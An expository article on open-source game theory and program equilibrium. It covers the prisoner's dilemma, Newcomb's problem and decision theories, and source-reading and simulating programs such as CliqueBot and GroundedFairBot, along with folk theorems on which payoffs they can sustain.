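# Program equilibrium, and how strategies that read source code are exploited by players who simulate them

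## What does it mean for players to read or predict one another?

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose an action and the result for every player depends on all their choices. In its standard models, a player may know what the others want and may reason about what they are likely to do, but cannot see how they decide. In open-source game theory, the players are computer programs, or institutions that follow written procedures, and each can inspect the others' source code (the text that specifies how a program behaves) before choosing an action. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They had in mind companies that read each other's bylaws as well as software that reads other software.

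A program that can read its opponent's code can decide whether to cooperate based on what it finds. Two such programs can form a stable pair, called a program equilibrium, and cooperate where ordinary players would not. But an opponent who has read a program can also predict what it will do and exploit it. Both possibilities are easiest to understand through two older problems, the prisoner's dilemma from game theory and Newcomb's problem from decision theory (the study of rational choice).

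### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, then at the Rand Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts.

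A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Silence counts as cooperation (with the other suspect, not with the prosecutor) and confession as defection. With points in place of prison terms, more being better, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the game these payoffs, the row player's first:

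| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if she defects. It is better by one point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Defecting is therefore still better when a player is unsure what the other will do. If she cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average, while defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Both players can reason this way, and if they do, each earns 1 instead of the 2 they would have earned by both cooperating.

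A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this game, since a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3, and when only one player defects, the cooperator would do better to defect too. Yet both players would do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) say that mutual cooperation "Pareto-dominates" mutual defection, meaning that at least one player does better and nobody does worse.

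All this concerns a single round. Players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection later, and much of the literature on the game deals with that case. Players in the one-shot game can't do this, so any reason to cooperate has to come from what they know about each other when they choose.

The case for defection looks weaker if the opponent is an exact copy. Two identical deterministic programs in identical positions must do the same thing, so they get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and neither can get 3 while the other gets 0. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes at length J. V. Howard, who compared the programs to two good students who, given the same sum, necessarily reach the same answer. The standard reply is that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so defecting still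 adds a point whatever the other copy does.

### Newcomb's problem

The same clash appears in Newcomb's problem, which has only one chooser. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box. She knows all of this when she chooses.

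| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. But *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time, so one-boxers collect $990,000 on average and two-boxers collect $11,000.

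Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and leaving it sends the other prisoner $1 million. I therefore get my million if and only if you leave your thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem I get it if and only if the predictor expects me to leave mine. Prediction by simulation links the two conditions. A predictor can find out what I will do by putting a replica of me in a replica of my situation and watching it. My fellow prisoner is such a replica, though probably a poor one.

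A replica can cause trouble even if it predicts poorly. Let q be the chance that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice it is. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more when q exceeds 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The prisoner's dilemma above has the same structure, with 2 in place of the million and 1 in place of the thousand. The extra payoff from defecting is proportionally much larger there, so the players' choices have to match more than 75% of the time before cooperators average more than defectors among players matched at that rate.

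### Three decision theories

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, they take both boxes because the prediction has already been made and nothing they do now can change what the boxes contain. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves, they defect because their choice can't affect the copy's.

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that they perform it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. They take one box because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there, and they cooperate with an exact copy because doing so is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too.

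Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and the closely related functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in more than one place. A copy of the agent runs the same procedure, and a good predictor contains an accurate model of it. The agent chooses the output that would be best given that the copy and the predictor's model will produce the same one, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

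Evidential and functional theorists agree on both problems for different reasons, but they disagree about other cases. In one, smoking does no harm, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist, in the standard version of the theory, gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and her decision doesn't affect it. However, functional decision theory requires the agent to reason from a logical impossibility. To compare options, she must ask what would follow if her decision procedure had a different output, but a deterministic procedure has only one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

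Causal decision theorists answer the charge that they end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that one-boxing can be irrational even if one-boxers prosper. Lewis held this view and would take both boxes however reliable the predictor, and confess in the prisoner's dilemma however alike the prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can still accept that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition prompts the favourable prediction. Both camps can therefore agree on which disposition is better to have before the predictor makes her prediction, but they still disagree about what to do afterwards.

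### Text and behaviour

Reading a program is different from predicting what it will do. Here are two Python programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each receives the opponent's source code as a string and returns "C" to cooperate or "D" to defect.

```
def A(opponent):
    return "C"

def B(opponent):
    if len(opponent) < 0:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

No string has a negative length, so B never reaches the line that returns "D". A and B therefore have the same behaviour, meaning that they give the same output on every possible input, even though their texts differ. Program A is known in the literature as CooperateBot. Changing its "C" to "D" produces DefectBot, which has nearly the same text but does the opposite on every input.

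Actual behaviour is a narrower notion that covers only what a program outputs in the game it is playing. When a program that cooperates with everyone except DefectBot plays against A, the two have the same actual behaviour, although their behaviour as a whole differs.

The crudest way for a program to use another's code is to compare the text with its own. If the two match, and neither program uses randomness, both will do the same thing. If they differ, the comparison reveals almost nothing about what the other program will do, so a program that relies on this test alone has no basis for cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call cooperation on this basis extremely fragile, since someone from a different community may write a slightly different version of the same program.

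Simulating the other program means running it to see what it outputs on a given input. The result doesn't depend on how the code is written, so A and B look exactly alike, and the method works even on programs too tangled to interpret, such as large neural networks. But if the opponent simulates too, each program runs the other, which runs the first again inside the simulation, and neither ever returns an answer unless something stops the regress.

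The remaining method is to prove facts about the other program. For B the proof takes only a line or two, because lengths are never negative and so B always cooperates. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could do. But a proof may be very long, or may not exist, and Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. Simulation and proof also overlap, since, as Duclaux and colleagues remark, a simulation that runs to the end is a proof of what the program does on that input.

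### Prediction, trust and exploitation

Here, a predictor is any player or part of the environment that acts on a forecast of an agent's choice. The forecast may come from simulation, proof or weaker evidence, and it can sometimes be wrong. Often the predictor needs to forecast the agent's policy, which is her full plan for every situation she might face, including situations that never arise.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would not pay once she was safe in the city, because paying would then gain her nothing. She knows this, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind.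 An evidential decision theorist is left behind too, because once she was in the city, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. An agent whose policy is to pay can promise honestly, so she gets the ride.

Being predictable can also leave a player open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program exploits another when it defects and the other cooperates, which gives the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates even with programs that defect against it. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates, but it gets only 1 against its own copy. Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the term needs a broader definition. Exploiting an agent means using knowledge of her policy to leave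 her worse off than she would have been with another policy available to her. For example, someone known to pay every ransom invites threats that would be pointless if she were known to refuse.

A player who wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to make itself easier to simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a player who acts through a robot and might make the robot easier to understand, or even help pay for the other player to simulate it. Whether this is wise depends on the game. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that the option to simulate can leave both players better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who can be simulated. They also construct games in which the option benefits one player at the other's expense, and games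 in which it harms both.

The hitchhiker is in the same position. Being readable saves her life for $1,000. But she values her life at $1,000,000, and if her policy is to honour any promise that costs less than that, a driver who can see this may ask for $900,000.

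## How can reading the other player's source code make cooperation stable?

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains a point because the other player's action stays the same. If the other player has submitted a program that reads her program before acting, her switch may change that program's action too. Defecting then no longer dominates, and some pairs of programs make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round.

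### The program game

Start with an ordinary game, the base game, with two players and payoffs u1 and u2. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Player 1's program P receives the text of player 2's program Q and outputs an action in the base game. Write run(P, Q) for that action. Q receives the text of P and outputs run(Q, P). Player 1's payoff in the program game is then

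U1(P, Q) = u1(run(P, Q), run(Q, P)),

and player 2's payoff U2 is u2 of the same two actions. A program equilibrium is a pair (P\*, Q\*) such that U1(P\*, Q\*) ≥ U1(P, Q\*) for every program P that player 1 could submit, and U2(P\*, Q\*) ≥ U2(P\*, Q) for every program Q that player 2 could submit. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The term comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, where programs may also output probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability 3/4". The computer then draws the action at random, and the payoffs are averages.

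The definition assumes that every program returns an action. Two programs that each begin by running the other would never return one, and the base game doesn't specify what happens to a player who makes no choice. Tennenholtz avoids the problem with a programming language that has comparisons and if-then-else statements but no loops, so every program stops. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) imposes a time limit. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) gives each player a default action, which she takes if her program runs forever or outputs something meaningless. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that all halt against one another. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and compare only programs that do.

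These conventions can affect the results. Rubinstein asks whether some program always makes the best reply to whatever its opponent's program does. In a game where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, such a program exists if they have the same default action, but not if their defaults differ. The simplest cooperative program avoids the issue because it compares two finite texts, and that comparison always ends.

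### CliqueBot

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here my_source is the program's own full text. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ and CliqueBot defects. The other program then earns 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating or something in between by randomising. Every deviation therefore earns at most 1 instead of 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The deviating program's cleverness makes no difference, because CliqueBot checks only whether the texts match. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since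 it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument. Submitting a different program really does cause the other program to act differently.

Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of CliqueBot and five copies of a program that always defects, in which each program plays every other once. Every program defects against the defectors, so they earn 9 points each. Each CliqueBot earns 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A small group of other programs that invaded a population of CliqueBots would do badly, because every CliqueBot would defect against them.

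Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game. If both players submit DefectBot, a player who switches to another program still meets defection and earns at most 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a pair of definite actions is an equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium. Reading source code therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one, but it does make the bad one easier to leave. A player facing DefectBot earns 1 whether she submits DefectBot or CliqueBot, so she loses nothing by switching to CliqueBot. Once she has switched, the other player can raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by submitting CliqueBot too.

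CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with its opponent's. In Tennenholtz's language, a built-in expression supplies it. Without that expression, a program can't contain a quotation of its whole text, because the quotation would have to include itself. Howard's solution is a program whose first half is a set of instructions and whose second half is a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and that the rest is the same words in quotation marks, so one quotation is enough to check both halves. Howard wrote this as a BASIC program of 37 lines, 18 of which repeat the 18 lines of instructions as data. LaVictoire and colleagues call the technique quining. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that programs in any general-purpose language can use it.

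R. P. McAfee, of the University of Western Ontario, first described such a program in an unpublished 1984 article. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, his version was a formula in recursion theory, the mathematics of what can be computed. Howard found the same solution independently and learned of McAfee's article only when the 1988 paper was about to go to print. Howard added the tournament and a program that could run on a computer. The idea of players who can read each other came from the game theorist Ken Binmore. He had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads, though he regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

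Rubinstein built on the work of Howard and McAfee. He defined a "machine game", in which the players choose machines rather than actions, and extended the result from the prisoner's dilemma to other two-player games. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" and proved a theorem that covers any number of players and randomised actions.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's theorem describes which payoffs programs can sustain. It uses two conditions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies yields it on average, where each player may randomise but the players do so independently. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold her when she makes her best reply. For player 1 this is

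v1 = min over s2 of max over a1 of u1(a1, s2),

where s2 ranges over player 2's strategies, including random ones, and a1 over player 1's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1 for each player, because the worst the other can do is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1. The theorem states that a pair of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player at least her minimax value.

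Suppose the strategies s1 and s2 yield such payoffs. Both players can reach them by submitting the same program, which compares the other program's text with its own. If the texts are identical, it plays s1 as player 1 or s2 as player 2. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that holds the other player to her minimax value. Two copies produce the intended payoffs, and a player who submits anything else doesn't gain, because she earns at most her minimax value. With more than two players, the program checks the others' texts in a fixed order and joins in punishing the first player whose text differs.

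In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax value. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, she has a strategy, possibly a random one, that earns at least this value on average whatever the other player does. If a pair of programs gave her less, she could gain by submitting a program that always plays that strategy.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem because it resembles the folk theorems about repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds. A program can detect a deviation in the other program's text and punish it immediately, even though the game is played only once.

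The players need not share the gains equally. Suppose that player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. With the payoffs used so far, player 1 averages 1 − p + 2q and player 2 averages 1 − q + 2p. Now suppose both submit the same program, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Against its copy, it always cooperates as player 1 but cooperates only three quarters of the time as player 2. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 2.25. Neither can gain by switching to another program, even one that always defects, because the other player's program would then defect and the switcher would average at most 1. If the program cooperated only half the time as player 2, player 1 would average exactly 1 and still have nothing to gain by switching. The theorem permits all these outcomes, as well as equal division and mutual defection, and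 gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

In this prisoner's dilemma, independent randomising can reach every weighted average of the four outcomes. In other games it can't. One that Rubinstein uses is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but player 1 prefers a and player 2 prefers b:

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
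| Player 1 chooses b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players could see the same coin toss, they could choose a on heads and b on tails, and each would average 1.5. If each tosses her own coin, they match only half the time and average 0.75 each. No pair of independent strategies that gives them equal average payoffs does better. Programs can sustain 0.75 each because it exceeds each player's minimax value of 2/3, but they can't sustain 1.5 without a shared coin.

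Tennenholtz acknowledged this limit and suggested that players might randomise over which program to submit. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) used jointly controlled lotteries, which are random draws that neither player can bias alone, to obtain the wider range of payoffs for two-player games. For example, suppose a program comes in two versions that differ only in whether they contain the number 0 or 1, and each player picks a version by tossing her own coin. When the programs read each other, both play action a if the numbers match and action b if they differ, and they punish a player whose program has any other text. As long as one player tosses fairly, the other can't bias the result by choosing her number deliberately. Each player averages 1.5 without needing a coin that both can see.

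### One extra space

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, but one of them types an extra space between `return` and `"C"`. The space doesn't change how the program runs, but each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference, and defects. The players earn 1 each instead of 2.

Howard raised this problem in the 1988 paper. Anyone can make a new self-recognising program by adding spaces to a line of the old one and changing the matching line of data. The result is a population of many almost identical types of program that cooperate only with their own type. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's program and McAfee's would have defected against each other.

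The objection doesn't refute the proof of equilibrium, since a player who knew the exact text of the other's CliqueBot would want to copy it. But the players submit their programs without seeing each other's, so they must agree on a text beforehand. They must also agree on payoffs, because the folk theorem allows many equilibrium outcomes. A program that offers an equal split and one that offers 1.5 and 2.25 will punish each other, just as two CliqueBots with different spacing do.

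These programs can be changed to cooperate with more opponents, but someone must still decide in advance which opponents qualify. A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but its author would have to foresee each of them and make sure that it would cooperate in return. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. This was also a reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player and so not playing a game. The economist Mikio Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to one that recognises a class of similar programs as kin.

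### Meaning instead of text

A natural remedy is to check what the other program does rather than how it is written. In *Program Equilibrium: A Program Reasoning Approach*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) first considered a program that cooperates if its opponent has the same meaning as itself, even if the text differs, but dismissed this as unrealistic because no practical programming language could make the comparison. Instead, they let each player's strategy depend on conditions about what the players do, such as "the other player cooperates". They took the idea from model checking, a method of verifying that a system, typically with finitely many states, satisfies a logical formula.

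In their framework a strategy is a small decision tree with a condition on each branch. For a single prisoner's dilemma it comes down to one condition: cooperate if it is true and defect if it is false. Since each player's condition can refer to the other's action, the conditions may form a circle. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore define a stable outcome as a combination of actions in which every player's action agrees with her own condition. Three pairs of strategies show what can happen:

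| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | if and only if player 1 cooperates | both cooperate |
| if and only if player 2 cooperates | if and only if player 1 cooperates | both cooperate; both defect |
| if and only if player 2 cooperates | if and only if player 1 defects | none |

This removes the dependence on exact wording, so writing "it is not the case that the other player doesn't cooperate" has the same effect as writing "the other player cooperates". A player who uses that condition also can't be exploited, because no outcome in which she cooperates and the other player defects is stable.

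But in the second row of the table, which contains the pair of strategies that matters most, the method doesn't determine what the players will do. Both cooperating satisfies the two conditions, and so does both defecting. In the third row, no outcome satisfies the conditions. LaVictoire and colleagues' main objection is that such a system of conditions may have several fixed points (outcomes consistent with all the conditions) or none, so it isn't an algorithm. Rubinstein had made a similar point in 1998 about the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which doesn't single out an action when both players follow it. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", which CliqueBot follows, avoids this problem because its test, though narrow, always gives an answer.

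Finding stable outcomes can also be hard. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any exist is NP-complete in general, so no known method handles every large case quickly. A single prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes, which are easy to check, but the ambiguity remains. To act on "I'll cooperate if you will", a program needs a procedure that settles on one answer. GroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, while FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

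## What happens when programs decide by simulating each other?

The most direct way to act on "I'll cooperate if you will" is to run the opponent's program and do whatever it does:

```
def CopyBot(opponent):
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and extra spaces in the opponent's text don't change its action. If the players submitted their programs in turn, CopyBot would even be enough to secure cooperation. As Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in the podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a player who submits such a program first gives the second player a reason to cooperate. The second player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

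But the players submit their programs simultaneously, and if both choose CopyBot, the programs simulate each other forever. Each run waits for the result of the run it started, so no run ever returns an action.

### GroundedFairBot

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) stopped this regress by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking at the opponent at all:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
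    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

Each call of random() draws a new number between 0 and 1, so with probability ε the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies what the opponent does.

When two copies meet, each run stops with probability ε and starts one more run with probability 1 − ε. The chance of at least k nested simulations is therefore (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.1, this is about 35% for ten simulations and 0.5% for fifty. It shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. An endless chain is conceivable, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but its probability is zero. The expected number of nested simulations is

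(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε,

which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

The two copies cooperate every time, however small ε is. The last run in the chain returns "C" because its random number fell below ε, and each run above it returns the same move, up to the real programs.

GroundedFairBot never compares texts, so the two players can write it differently and choose different values of ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) requires only that at least one of the two values be positive. CopyBot is GroundedFairBot with ε = 0, so it cooperates with GroundedFairBot, but two CopyBots simulate each other forever. CliqueBot defects against both programs because it defects against every text except its own.

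### Does it pay to submit something else?

Suppose one player submits GroundedFairBot and the other submits a program that defects against it with probability p. In the simulation, that program receives the same input as in the real game, so it defects there with probability p too. GroundedFairBot therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used so far, a player's own defection adds 1 to her payoff and the other player's defection takes away 2. The deviating player averages

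2 + p − 2(1 − ε)p = 2 − p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the more often she defects, the more she loses, and if ε is exactly 1/2, she breaks even. Two GroundedFairBots are therefore a program equilibrium whenever ε is positive and at most 1/2. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects earns 1.2 instead of 2. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The other player's defection then lowers her payoff by 3 instead of 2, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

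Submitting a program that runs forever doesn't help either if the rules count failure to answer as defection. GroundedFairBot also runs forever whenever it simulates such a program, so the result is the same as against DefectBot.

The calculation assumes that the random draws in each run are independent and that a program can't detect whether its run is real or simulated. A program that could detect this would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3. Because the draws are independent, a program that defects half the time may defect in the simulation and cooperate in the real game, or the reverse. In this prisoner's dilemma, the mismatch doesn't affect the average payoffs, because defecting changes the payoffs by the same amounts whatever the other player does. In other games, the averages also depend on how often each pair of actions occurs.

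The choice of ε involves a trade-off between computing time and what an unconditional defector can gain:

| ε | Expected simulations against a copy | DefectBot's payoff against GroundedFairBot | GroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

### More than one simulation

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. GroundedFairBot's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's simulated move takes the place of the previous move. The same construction works for other two-player games. The player picks an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. With probability ε the program plays the opening move, and otherwise it simulates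 the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move.

This covers only strategies that look at the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, needs the whole history. A program would have to run several simulations to check several earlier moves, and the argument that the chain of simulations ends would no longer hold.

The same problem arises with three players if each program simulates both others. Let h be the chance that a run finishes. A run finishes if it stops at once, which has probability ε, or if it starts two simulations and both finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the chance of finishing is no higher than the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1/9, so the programs hang at least eight times out of nine.

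Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number of simulations from exploding and is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In one three-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1 point, including herself, while a defector keeps 2 points for herself. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). She gains a point when she defects but loses a point for each of the others who defects, so she does no better by defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

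However, copying a random opponent fails when players need to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or defect and take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting, but loses 3 if player 3 defects in return and 3 more if player 1 moves points away from her, so deterring her takes both punishments. But if player 1 runs one simulation and sees player 3 defect, he can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2.

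### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the start of the list, the program plays its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Each program first works out what every program would do if the list began at 0.04. This is round one, in which they all play an opening move. Starting the list at 0.81 gives round two, and starting it at 0.35 gives round three. The real game is round four. All the simulations stop at 0.04, however many there are, so the programs finish with probability 1. The programs also reconstruct the same three rounds, so each can identify which one defected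 first. A shortened list looks like any other list, so a program can't tell a simulated round from the real one.

The players are in effect playing a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Any feasible payoffs that give each player more than her minimax value are the payoffs of some equilibrium if ε is small enough. Feasible payoffs include averages that require a shared coin, so each player can average 1.5 in the Battle of the Sexes, which Tennenholtz's programs couldn't achieve.

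The players still have to coordinate, but they don't have to agree on the exact text of a program. They must use the same list of random numbers, and the correspondence with a repeated game also requires the same ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but Oesterheld told Filan that the outcome is harder to predict. Each program also has a private list of random numbers, and the programs in the equilibrium punish any player whose program uses its private list. Filan objected that players might not think to agree on this rule, since a player could naturally assume she may use her private numbers as she likes.

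If nobody supplies a shared list, the players could each put a random seed in their program and combine the seeds to generate the list, as in a jointly controlled lottery. But finite seeds can generate only finitely many lists, so there is a longest possible history. A program that reached it could infer that it was in the real game and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, finding this case would take more computation than it was worth.

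DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, found another way to make simulations of several players stop together. They use a shared device that detects how deeply nested each run is and gives all runs at the same depth the same signal to stop or continue. Their programs return probabilities instead of single actions, so a program can read directly from another's output that it would defect, for example, a tenth of the time. They also let players hold private information and decide whether to disclose it.

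### Separate random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program simulates the others using its own, and two programs may reconstruct quite different histories. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of two players who are supposed to punish a third, Alice, together. One sees Alice defect in its simulation and defects in response, while the other cooperates because it simulated a history in which everyone cooperated.

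This does no harm if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, because the average payoffs then depend only on how often each action is played. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, for payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that exceed each player's minimax value. The theorem covers the game in which player 1 moves points between the other two, where cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

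In other games, a player can benefit from defecting only occasionally. Suppose two players are meant to play s1 and s2, which give player 1 a payoff of v1. She switches to some other strategy s′ with probability q, and player 2 answers with R(s′) when he sees this in simulation. She can arrange her random choices so that he sees it with probability at most q, independently of whether she deviates in the real game. An equilibrium therefore requires a response rule R such that

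v1 ≥ u1((1 − q)s1 + q s′, (1 − q)s2 + q R(s′))

for every q and s′, with a similar condition for player 2. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can't sustain payoffs that violate the condition, and that they can sustain them if every deviation costs at least some fixed positive multiple of q.

One of their examples is a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. If player 1 sends and player 2 returns, they earn $4 and $2. Now suppose player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 punishes him by keeping her $3 with probability q. Player 2 averages

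(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²,

which is $2.25 at q = 1/4. He gains, so these programs can't sustain the fair outcome.

A different pair of programs removes player 2's incentive to keep the $4. Player 2's program always returns the $4 and simulates nobody. Player 1's program simulates player 2's twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if the $4 is returned both times. If player 2 switches to a program that keeps the $4 with probability q, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³ dollars, which never exceeds the $2 earned by always returning it. The simulations cause no regress because only player 1's program simulates.

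Even so, no scheme based on simulation alone recovers the full folk theorem without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the other programs only by running them, and runs them only on each other or on other simulationist programs. Without the last restriction, a program could run its opponent against something like CliqueBot, and the result might reveal something about the opponent's text.

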